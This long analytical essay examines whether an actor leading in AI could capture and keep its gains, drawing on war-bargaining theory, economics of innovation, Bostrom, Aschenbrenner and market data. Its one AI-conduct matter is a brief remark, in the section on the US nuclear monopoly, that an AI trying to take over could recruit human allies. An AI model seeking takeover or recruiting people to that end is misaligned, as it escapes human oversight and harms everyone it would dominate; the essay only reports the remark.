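# Whether a leading actor could capture and hold the value created by advanced AI

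## What the prize of AI dominance is and why preventive reasoning depends on it

The prize of dominance in artificial intelligence (AI) is what an actor gains by leading that it would not have had otherwise. The actor may be a company, a state or an alliance, and the gain may be money, military strength or political power. Nobody knows how large the prize would be or how much of it a leader could keep, yet the case for two drastic policies depends on both. One is racing for the lead, and the other is preventive attack, which means using force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

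Both policies have prominent advocates. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a US congressional commission in 2024 urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They also quote President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On the side of sabotage, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe in *Superintelligence Strategy* a regime of deterrence in which rivals would answer any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI by sabotaging its projects. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

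An advantage is insurmountable only if it lasts. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the case for dominance includes the belief that, past a certain point, the leader can hold its lead indefinitely or even widen it. If that belief is wrong, and everyone else gets the gains soon after the leader does, actors have less reason to race or to fear losing.

### Preventive war as a problem of promises

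*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) points out that war between rational states is hard to explain, because fighting destroys things both sides value and both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly what the war would have settled. The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives a toy example. If Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville, Weakville can hand over 80% of the expected spoils, and both countries avoid the losses of a war.

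Fearon finds two main reasons why such bargains fail. States hide their strength and resolve from each other, and they cannot make binding promises. Preventive war comes from the second, which political scientists call the commitment problem.

Suppose state A is rising and state B is declining, and B could fight today with fair odds. A would rather not fight while it is weak, so it promises B good terms for years to come. But no court or police force can make states keep such promises, and once A is strong it will demand whatever its new strength can extract. B knows this. The most A can give B today is everything they are disputing today, and if that does not make up for the worse terms B will face later, B does better to attack. This can happen even if neither state misreads the other or is unusually greedy.

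Fearon's declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown, so B does not have to expect an invasion either. The example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but its control of oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power has to be. Let Δ be the coming rise in A's chance of winning a war, and d the fraction of everything at stake that a war would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, B prefers to fight now whenever

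Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, B fights when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, since a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. The model is very simple, but it shows that the preventive argument depends on a fast shift in relative power that is large compared with the damage war would do.

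A lead in AI could be such a change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States might reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they find two obstacles. Penalties that would restrain a government today might not deter one that AI had made vastly stronger. Once domination became possible, even a government with modest aims might change them or be replaced by another government.

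None of this makes a preventive war over AI likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that officials may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction, and that the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would grow if one side were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

### Does abundance remove the motive?

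In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argues that advanced AI could make fighting over resources pointless. He compares a modest expansion of the world's resources with an enormous one. Suppose two parties each start with half a unit. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other drops from 0.5 to 0.15 units and has a strong reason to resist. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, the party left with 10% has 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

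Drexler also assumes that people value proportional gains, so utility follows the logarithm of resources. In the thousandfold case, an even split multiplies each party's holdings by 1,000 and a 90% share multiplies them by 1,800, which are logarithmic gains of 6.9 and 7.5. With only 50% growth, the gains are 0.41 and 0.99, so taking 90% more than doubles the gain. An attempt to take 90% may also fail. If failure leaves the party where it started, the attempt is better than an even split only when its chance of success is above about 41% in the modest case and about 92% in the thousandfold case.

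This argument depends mostly on risk. On a plain logarithmic scale, the step from a 50% share to a 90% share is worth the same 0.59 however large the total, so abundance by itself does not make the extra share less desirable. Drexler's later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, responds with a psychological argument that someone living on $100,000 a year would care much more about rising to $200,000 than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. That is probably true of people thinking about their own consumption. Governments thinking about each other may be different, and the essay grants that the value some actors place on power over others "remains problematic".

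The obvious reply to Drexler is that greater abundance also makes dominance more valuable. Patell and Guest argue that a promise of restraint is credible only if the leader would lose more by breaking it than even an aggressive leader could gain by exploiting its dominance, and that gain could be enormous. Sums that would deter a government now may be trivial in an economy that AI has multiplied. Timing makes the problem worse, because a rising state has to fund concessions from its current economy when the stakes lie in a far larger future one. According to the LessWrong post, a share in the abundance would be very attractive compared with the risk of nuclear war, but a state that had come to dominate could go back on any promise to share.

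This reply assumes that the winner can keep the larger pie away from the loser. If the leader's AI multiplies output a thousandfold but its methods reach the follower within a year, the follower's economy also grows and its odds in a war recover, so Powell's Δ stays small or does not last. Fearon notes that the commitment problem eases when the sources of power can pass from the rising state to the declining one. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to allow others compensating gains, which weakened the motive for preventive war. The spread of techniques and capabilities to rivals, called diffusion, would have a similar effect without the leader's consent. Patell and Guest observe that rivals who believe a lead is temporary need reassurance only until they catch up.

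Even a small share of a thousandfold gain would be a lot of money, but it would not shift the balance of power much if the follower had grown by nearly as much. So we can infer little about the leader's advantage from the total gain without knowing the leader's value capture, the share of an innovation's total benefit that its maker keeps.

### Why ideas leak and machines do not

Economists use two properties, rivalry and excludability, to judge whether an owner can keep a good's benefits to itself. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) defines a good as rival if one person's use of it precludes another's, and excludable if the owner can prevent others from using it. A loaf of bread is both. Rivalry depends only on technology, but excludability also depends on the law. Copying a computer program's code costs almost nothing, for instance, but encryption or copyright may prevent it.

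Ideas are non-rival. A second paper from the same year, *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (Romer, 1990), illustrates this with two thefts reported in newspapers. Two former employees of the chemical company Du Pont demanded $10 million for not revealing how it made Lycra. Another firm used illicitly acquired drawings and formulas to copy turbine blades whose design, according to General Electric, had cost more than $200 million. Du Pont could still make Lycra and General Electric could still make its blades, but they stood to lose the ability to exclude others from doing the same.

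Such designs are also partly excludable. If a firm could not stop anyone else from using its design, it would have no commercial reason to pay for the research. But exclusion is seldom complete, so some of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing for it. Possession is usually enough to keep others from using a rival good such as a car, but the owner of a design has to rely on secrecy, law or technical protection, any of which can fail.

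AI is a stack of goods with different properties, and a leader's hold on the stack varies from layer to layer.

| Layer | Rival? | What could keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| Published techniques | No | Very little, once they are public |
| Trade secrets, such as unpublished training methods | No | Secrecy and employment contracts |
| Model weights, the trained parameters of a model | No | Computer security and law |
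| Chips | Yes | Possession and limits on sales |
| Data centres | Yes | Possession and control of the site |
| Goods AI helps to make | A pill is rival, its formula is not | Possession of the object; patents or secrecy for the design |

The layers depend on each other. A thief could copy a model's weights without depriving the owner of them, but the thief's supply of chips would limit how much it could use the copy. Chips are rival, though any number of firms could use the same chip design. Romer treats a skill as rival because the person who has it cannot be in two places at once, but a researcher who changes employers can take the old employer's secrets along. Competitors might therefore learn a leader's methods quickly, while the leader keeps its advantage in hardware for years.

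### Three prizes and four possible winners

Arguments about dominance often conflate three prizes: a larger share of world income, military superiority and political control. Evidence that an actor could win one may be only weak evidence that it could win the others. For example, a country whose firms earn most of the world's AI profits might still be unable to disarm a nuclear rival.

Drexler's argument fits income better than it fits the other prizes, because growth can make everyone richer at once. But income can also become a source of power. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether the leading country could end up with nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

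Military superiority is relative, so no army gains it if all improve equally. A decisive military advantage over a nuclear power is also hard to gain because, according to Katzke and Futerman in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), it would have to undermine that power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. They add that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, the state that led its development would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage. A different state might benefit more by using AI more widely.

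Political control means getting others to obey. Its extreme form is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that this standard is relative, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, under which the leader must also be able to sustain its position indefinitely. Control is also rival in Romer's sense, because two governments cannot both have final authority over the same territory, however much the economy grows. Drexler's abundance would therefore do little to satisfy an actor that wants control for its own sake.

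It also matters whether a company or a state holds the prize. A company with the best model earns revenue but has no army, and its government may get only taxes and the right to buy the product. Rivals may ignore this difference. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Those researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival could therefore launch a preventive attack over a prize that the attacked state does not hold.

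Unlike a firm, a state can tax, conscript and restrict exports, but it may contain several AI firms that compete to sell abroad. A bloc of allies commands more resources but has to divide the winnings. Forethought also raises the concern that members who join forces to outgrow outsiders set a precedent, and that some of them might later do the same to the rest. The winner could also be a small group inside a state. Forethought considers a coup whose leaders use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. Such a group could keep very tight control of the country's gains, and would exclude most citizens from them.

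### How the prize can shrink

Followers may copy a leader's AI. They can read what the leader publishes, hire its staff, steal its files or take apart its products, and each success narrows the gap in capability. Copying threatens all three prizes, because a follower with similar AI can compete for customers, build comparable weapons and refuse the leader's orders.

Much of the value may go to customers. The leader can stay ahead and still keep only a modest share, because competition between suppliers forces prices down towards cost. A hospital that pays a few dollars for a diagnosis worth thousands keeps the difference, and if the hospital is abroad, that gain goes abroad too. This competition is more certain to reduce the leader's income than its military strength, since a government can buy weapons at home and forbid their sale elsewhere.

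Ruling may instead use up the prize. A winner that wants control has to watch, police, supply and pay the people it controls, and they may resist or work badly. It must also keep its own officials and soldiers loyal, or keep control of the machines that replace them. All of this uses resources the winner has gained, and the amount needed can grow with the size of what it has taken.

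## The view that a leader could take the gains and keep them

Some writers think a leader could pull so far ahead that its rivals would never catch up, and that this could happen before copying or competition had much reduced its gains. The think tank RAND contrasts this view with one from the economics of technology, in which rivals gradually erode an early lead by imitating and investing.

### Why a lead might not erode

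Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a lasting lead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He accepts that imitation helps followers, but doubts that it helps them more the further they fall behind. A racing cyclist just behind the leader is sheltered from the wind, but loses that shelter by dropping too far back. Similarly, a laboratory that is months behind can probably use the leader's latest idea, but one that is several generations behind may not understand it or may lack the systems it runs on. A leader far enough ahead might also stop its secrets from leaking, or sabotage its competitors. If AI systems did the research, there would be no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

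Bostrom then compares the usual gap between competitors with the length of the takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. For six strategic technologies of the Cold War, among them the atomic bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile, the nearest follower trailed the leader by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a leader even one month ahead finishes before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it together and none gets far ahead.

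The outcome is less obvious in the middle case, where the two projects' takeoffs overlap. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. It then reaches strong superintelligence in another three months. When the leader gets there, the follower is only six months into its takeoff, so it is vastly less capable and still three months from speeding up. Bostrom thinks the leader could use that time to disable the competing projects and make its control permanent.

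### A century of weapons research in a decade

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to war in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He writes of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, he argues, it will soon produce billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best humans. If they worked on weapons, he says, they could make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

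Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead would mean. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and time to dig in, and the US-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, and the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts the losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks for the coalition, and 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq.

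A century of progress in a decade is ten times the old pace. At that speed, a leader needs two or three years to open up a gap like the one in the Gulf War, which fits Aschenbrenner's statement that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive. A six-month lead would amount to 25 years of military technology only if research ran at 50 times the old pace, and a two-month lead only if it ran at 150 times. Aschenbrenner does think that "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, partly because the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, before the leader had built any new weapons.

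The coalition also had its weapons in the field, with trained crews, when the war began. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build more robot factories, which would then build billions of drones. He expects this advantage to hold even against nuclear powers. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This is the most speculative part of his case. A disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time, since a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

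Aschenbrenner did not think that the United States would keep its lead automatically. He expected China to build large computing clusters quickly, and to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories tightened their security very soon. He thought the most important secrets could be explained in an hour-long phone call.

### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted AI that could do any remote job by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI about a year later. Those dates are still ahead, but many of his shorter-term forecasts have come true. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes Stephen Witt of the *New Yorker*, who wrote that spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spies have targeted AI companies, traditional software firms are struggling, and AI outperforms people with doctorates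 at intellectual tasks. AI revenue grew more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. He had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by the middle of the year, but when Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had the AI model Claude check the forecasts in March, the best figure it found was $60 billion.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts were less accurate than his technical ones. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counts eight forecasts about technology and infrastructure that had come true by May 2026, and eight others that had failed. The failures include a voluntary merger of the laboratories, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. Edison (2026), in a two-year scorecard also titled *Situational Awareness*, marks one forecast as clearly wrong, namely that open-source models would fade.

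These failures matter more than the successes in judging whether a lead lasts. Aschenbrenner was mostly right about how fast AI would improve, but his forecasts of the steps that would have kept AI under American control were mostly wrong. Even his accurate forecast about Chinese spies is evidence that a lead is hard to keep.

He has since become more confident about the technology. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports on the letter he sent to investors in November 2026. According to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a report for the Chinese company Tencent, he expects 2027 to bring roughly three years of progress at the 2024 pace, and the leading laboratories' combined revenue to pass an annual rate of $1 trillion by the end of that year. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in these forecasts, since his fund's largest private holding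 is the AI company Anthropic. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026.

### Customers without bargaining power

Aschenbrenner mostly has in mind a rival with strong laboratories of its own. Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), writes about the 193 countries without a developer of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. He assumes that AI will keep improving and that American developers will collect most of the economic gains, and asks what happens to everyone else.

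Americans can vote for a government that taxes or regulates the AI companies, but people in other countries cannot, although AI will disrupt their economies too. They may still be able to buy AI, and Leicht expects them to live better than they do today. But their exports would buy a shrinking share of the world economy as it grew mainly outside their countries. They would have little to offer the countries that own frontier AI, and little military or industrial power to refuse their demands. Leicht calls this the permanent periphery.

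Even if customers get most of the value of advanced AI, a leader could still have a great deal of power, because the supplier's government can threaten to cut foreign customers off. Aschenbrenner's plan for after the race would similarly have the United States share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with its defeated rivals in return for their promise not to build dangerous systems.

Leicht cites recent examples of governments and companies restricting access to AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a short list of American organisations, and Washington objected when the company wanted to widen the list. OpenAI then limited the release of a cybersecurity model. Later the US government used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, which in effect cut off worldwide access to Claude Fable 5, the leading model at the time. Leicht sees lasting reasons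 for such limits. Developers worry about misuse and about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of theirs, and they may not have enough computing power to serve everyone.

Leicht also points to ways out of this dependence. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea makes the memory, and Taiwan makes the chips. Other countries could offer land and electricity for data centres in exchange for access to the models that run there, and the United States would find it hard to break such a deal without losing computing power it had already paid for. He doubts that any of these positions would be permanent, but while they last, the United States would also depend on these countries.

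The threat of a cut-off is also much weaker if someone else sells a model that is nearly as good. Leicht expects such followers to fade, because the cost of computing is rising faster than the money they can raise, and because Chinese firms seem to be giving up on open release. Edison's June 2026 scorecard suggests the opposite about open models. Even if Leicht is right, he has mainly shown that a leader could gain power over countries without frontier AI, not over a rival with good laboratories, which is the case that matters most for preventive attack.

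### Models that outsiders cannot test

Another argument for a durable lead is that the real gap is larger than it looks in public comparisons. These cover only the models that outsiders can use, while the leading laboratories have stronger ones in house. Leicht notes that by late May 2026 a handful of American firms had gained a two-month head start with the most capable model. Under an executive order, the US government can get exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before their release.

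A laboratory can use an unreleased model for its own research. 晓静 reports that, according to Aschenbrenner's letter, Anthropic used about 15% of its computing power to run Claude internally in September 2026. Followers also cannot distil a model they cannot query, so withholding it may slow them down as well as hide how far behind they are.

How much this adds to the lead depends on what followers are hiding. A follower's calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and

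true lag = public lag + time the leader holds models back − time the follower does.

A public gap of four months means a true lag of six months if the leader holds its models back for three months and the follower for one. If both hold them back equally long, the public gap equals the true lag. The Mythos case shows that leaders do withhold models, but estimating the true lag also requires knowing the follower's delay. Withholding a model also costs a company the revenue from selling it. A government willing to pay for secrecy could sustain it for longer than a firm that needs customers.

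### Models that assume a single winner

Some formal work on AI races seems to support the view that the winner keeps everything, but only because the author has put that in at the start. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two states that are deciding when to deploy AGI. AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It works as intended with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. S is the share of the value that goes to the follower. The leader's payoff is

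(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe costs both states the same, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

This means two states may race to deploy AGI even when each expects to end up worse off, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not stop them. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region".

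The result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that S, the follower's share of the value V, is about zero. Tan, citing Bostrom, argues that AGI would let its first owner dominate every field. If the follower gets a quarter of the value instead, V has to be twice as large for leading to be worthwhile. If it gets 40%, V has to be five times as large, and with equal shares there is no reason to race. Tan notes this last case and suggests a treaty to share the winnings. But if followers get some of the gains anyway, S is above zero even without a treaty.

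A simpler game implicitly relies on the same assumption. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the case for racing, which the paper rejects. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if the state that stayed out got more than 2 instead of 0, staying out would be the better choice for a state whose rival was racing.

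### Rivals who are only slightly behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the first state to build AGI would dominate at all. If we number the levels of AI capability, dominance might require level 30 against a rival at level 15. Advocates of racing seem to imagine instead some level at which AI defeats everything below it, including the level just before. Very advanced AI might well overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but that doesn't mean it would overwhelm a country one level behind. A leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate if followers can copy, steal or sabotage its work.

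AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* defends the possibility of dominance, but it begins with a version of an old objection, that there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the leader and that they will form coalitions against it. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) adds that a rival needs only the means to resist, which usually take less time to build than the means to dominate.

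Defenders reply that "slightly behind" is ambiguous, because a rival a few months behind may be far behind in capability if progress is fast enough. In *My takeaways from AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) thinks open-source models would be too far behind to hold the leading systems in check if the move to superintelligence took only a year.

One of Bostrom's equations shows how this could happen. He supposes that AI capability doubles every 18 months until the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else put together. After that, its contribution grows with its capability, so progress speeds up until the equation gives infinite capability 18 months later. Suppose two projects follow this path six months apart and neither copies the other. When the leader reaches the point of equal contribution, it is 1.26 times as capable as the follower. A year later it is 2.3 times as capable,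 and after 17 months about 8 times.

Bostrom offers the equation only as an illustration, and real progress would eventually run into physical limits, but the equation shows what the reply depends on. If both projects grew at the same steady exponential rate, the leader would remain 1.26 times as capable as the follower while the lag stayed at six months. The leader's relative advantage would grow sharply only if the growth rate itself rose and the follower could not catch up by copying.

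晓静 reports an estimate by METR, an evaluation organisation, that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. At that pace, a six-month lead equals more than eleven months of progress at the old rate. That is still far less than the decades that separated the two sides in the Gulf, so the defenders of this view need progress to accelerate much more.

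Experts disagree about how likely that is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discuss whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Even at 20%, a government could not safely ignore the defenders' reply.

### What a lasting lead requires

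To keep the gains, a leader must be far ahead in capability, not just in months, when rivals try to stop it. It must also have kept most of what it knows from leaking before then, and be able to turn its capability into control over other people.

The United States had a chance to try this between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks it may have been in a position to achieve a decisive military advantage. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated launching or threatening a first strike to keep the monopoly. The government did neither, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Bostrom suggests that a state might hold back because it does not want to gamble what it has for a chance at more, because its leaders fear being overthrown by their own allies, or because a war of conquest would do terrible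 harm. He argues that a state that could disarm everyone else without killing anyone would do much less harm.

In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of this chapter led by Grace (2014), one participant offered the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a small group with better technology defeating millions. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local rebels had also helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo answered that an AI trying to take over could find human allies too.

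The AI researcher Paul Christiano was more sceptical in the same discussion. He thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

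## The view that the gains would pass to imitators and customers

Inventors have usually kept only a small part of the value of their inventions. Imitators compete with them, prices fall, and customers get most of the benefit. Christiano expects AI to behave like other technologies unless its progress is very sudden. If it does behave like them, the leader in AI will also keep only a small part of the value it creates, even if it stays ahead.

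### Who profits from an invention

In 1973 the British company EMI entered the US market with the CT scanner, which makes cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead in that market. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the scanner, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover.

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of the economist Teece's well-known 1986 paper, explains such failures by how easily others can copy an invention and who owns the other assets needed to sell it. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup is easy to protect, while the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best solution to a planning problem, is almost impossible to protect. Teece thinks strong protection is the exception, because competitors can often design around a patent at modest cost.

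He uses the term "complementary assets" for the other things a seller needs, including factories, sales staff, repair services and, for a computer, software. Some are easy to buy, such as most equipment for making running shoes. Others are specialised, and their owners have much more power over the inventor. EMI's scanner was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and maintenance that EMI could not provide. General Electric and a smaller American company, Technicare, already supplied hospitals and were able to copy the scanner's main features.

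IBM had the opposite experience with its 1981 personal computer. The technology was ordinary and most of the parts came from other companies, but buyers trusted IBM and shops wanted to stock its products. IBM also published technical information that helped other firms write software for the machine. By mid-1983, at least 3,000 hardware and software products were available for it. Competitors then sold compatible computers and took market share from IBM. Most of these competitors still had to buy an operating system from Microsoft and processors from Intel, so those two suppliers earned much of the profit.

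In the extreme case, according to Teece, an invention is easy to copy and other firms have an airtight monopoly over a specialised asset that every seller needs. Those firms could then take all the profit and leave the inventor with nothing.

Early in an industry's life, companies try very different designs, and a follower may improve on the inventor's and set the standard itself. AI may still be at this stage. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. In each, a leading laboratory made an advance, and others then worked out how and copied it.

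By Teece's reasoning, an AI laboratory is in a weak position if its methods leak and it must rent computing power and reach customers through other companies. Google is in a stronger position because it designs its own AI chips and owns data centres, a search engine and the software on most of the world's phones.

Teece also applies the argument to countries. The American company RCA did most of the work to develop colour television, but US firms could not compete in manufacturing and missed the largest part of the profit. A foreign government that offers only its own market can also demand part of the profit on sales there, while one whose country is the cheapest place in the world to make the product can bargain for part of the profit on sales everywhere. Taiwan is closer to the second position because of its chip factories, while most countries that buy AI are in the first.

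### The two per cent estimate

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Schumpeterian profits, named after Joseph Schumpeter, are the extra profits that firms make from innovation.

When better methods lower a firm's costs, the firm can keep its prices up and earn more, or competition can force it to pass the saving on to customers. If firms keep most of the savings, profits should rise strongly with productivity. Nordhaus tested this with data on the American economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and found only a weak effect. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain, and judged that this share then shrank by about 20% a year.

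If a is the share that innovators keep at first, λ the rate at which they lose it and r the discount rate, which makes later gains count for less, then their share of the total value is

a × r / (r + λ).

With a at 7%, λ at 20% and r at 9%, innovators keep 2.2% of the value. If their share never eroded, they would still keep only 7%. If they kept everything at first and then lost a fifth of it each year, they would keep 31%. A leader in AI could therefore keep most of the value only if a were much higher and λ much lower for AI than Nordhaus's figures.

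Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the estimate to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the benefit. The alchemist of the title, who can turn lead into gold, would be rich only until other people learned the method and gold became cheap.

The 2.2% is an average over all productivity growth, including improvements that nobody could own, such as better management. Some innovators, such as those with strong drug patents, kept far more. The data also come from an economy with many competing firms, so they are weak evidence of how much a single seller of a much better AI could keep.

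For questions about war and peace, it matters even more that most of the customers were American. Innovating firms kept about 2% of the value, but the United States kept far more because its citizens and companies got much of the rest. An AI company could similarly keep only a small share while its country gained a great deal. If AI added $10 trillion a year to the world's output, a 2.2% share would still be $220 billion a year.

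### Spreading a technology instead of inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks that in past industrial revolutions, a country's rise depended more on how well it spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful in almost every industry, than on its lead in important new industries. Many historians emphasize that lead, citing industries such as textiles in the first industrial revolution and chemicals in the second. Spreading a general-purpose technology took decades, and a country that did it better than its rivals grew faster for a long time and eventually turned its wealth into military and political power.

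In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals. But the United States used machine tools in more industries and trained many ordinary engineers who could adapt the tools to new uses, and it became the leading economy. A century later, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that Japan failed to do so because American businesses used computers more widely.

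RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies this idea to American policy. It argues that the competition is more likely to be a marathon, won by the country that makes the best use of AI across its economy, than a sprint. National security officials, it says, are preparing for a sprint in which the first country to build AGI wins, probably within a few years. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China, including those to invent the best AI, to use it in the armed forces and the economy, and to shape the AI that the rest of the world buys.

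Fast adoption can also do damage. Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that countries should compete for the net benefits of AI, meaning the gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that puts unreliable AI into its hospitals or power grid might then fall behind one that adopted AI more slowly.

If Ding is right, being first to build a powerful model is worth much less than advocates of racing believe. But three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and AI differs from electricity in relevant ways. Factories had to replace their machines and change their layouts to benefit much from electric motors, while a firm can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. AI could also do some of the engineering work needed to adapt it to each industry, which would make a country's supply of engineers less important.

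The larger problem is that Ding describes a process that takes decades, while Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a few years, or even months, to be decisive. If AI progressed as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, the race could be over before the advantages of wide adoption had much effect. Ding's cases are better evidence about a world in which AI improves quickly but no country gets a sudden military advantage.

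### How fast a new model loses its customers

The AI market now offers more direct evidence. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue, the yearly total if sales continued at the current rate, at more than $65 billion in August 2026. They report that two cheap open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that brought in that money. Some investors fear that AI models will become a commodity, so similar that nobody can charge much for a better one, but Cloutier and colleagues think the outlook for the leading laboratories is better than that.

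*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how long a model keeps its customers. It uses data from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from almost every major company. The paper tracks weekly sales volume, prices and independent test results for 358 model versions from 41 companies, from February 2024 to October 2026.

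They defined a frontier version as one among the most capable 10% on sale when it came out. They started counting in its fourth week, once customers had had time to adopt it. Twelve weeks later the typical frontier version had lost half of its share of the market's revenue, and after a year it had about 4% of that share left. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, brought in more than 80% of paid revenue on the marketplace in early 2025. Anthropic released a successor in late February, and a month later Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lost three quarters of that share. Competitors were also releasing new models in those weeks.

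Competitors' newer models took about four fifths of the share that frontier versions lost. The company's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers switch between its versions. The two estimates come from different models of demand, so they do not add up to exactly 100%. Price cuts on older models had almost no effect. The result is fairly robust, though a different definition of the frontier lowers the competitors' part to about two thirds.

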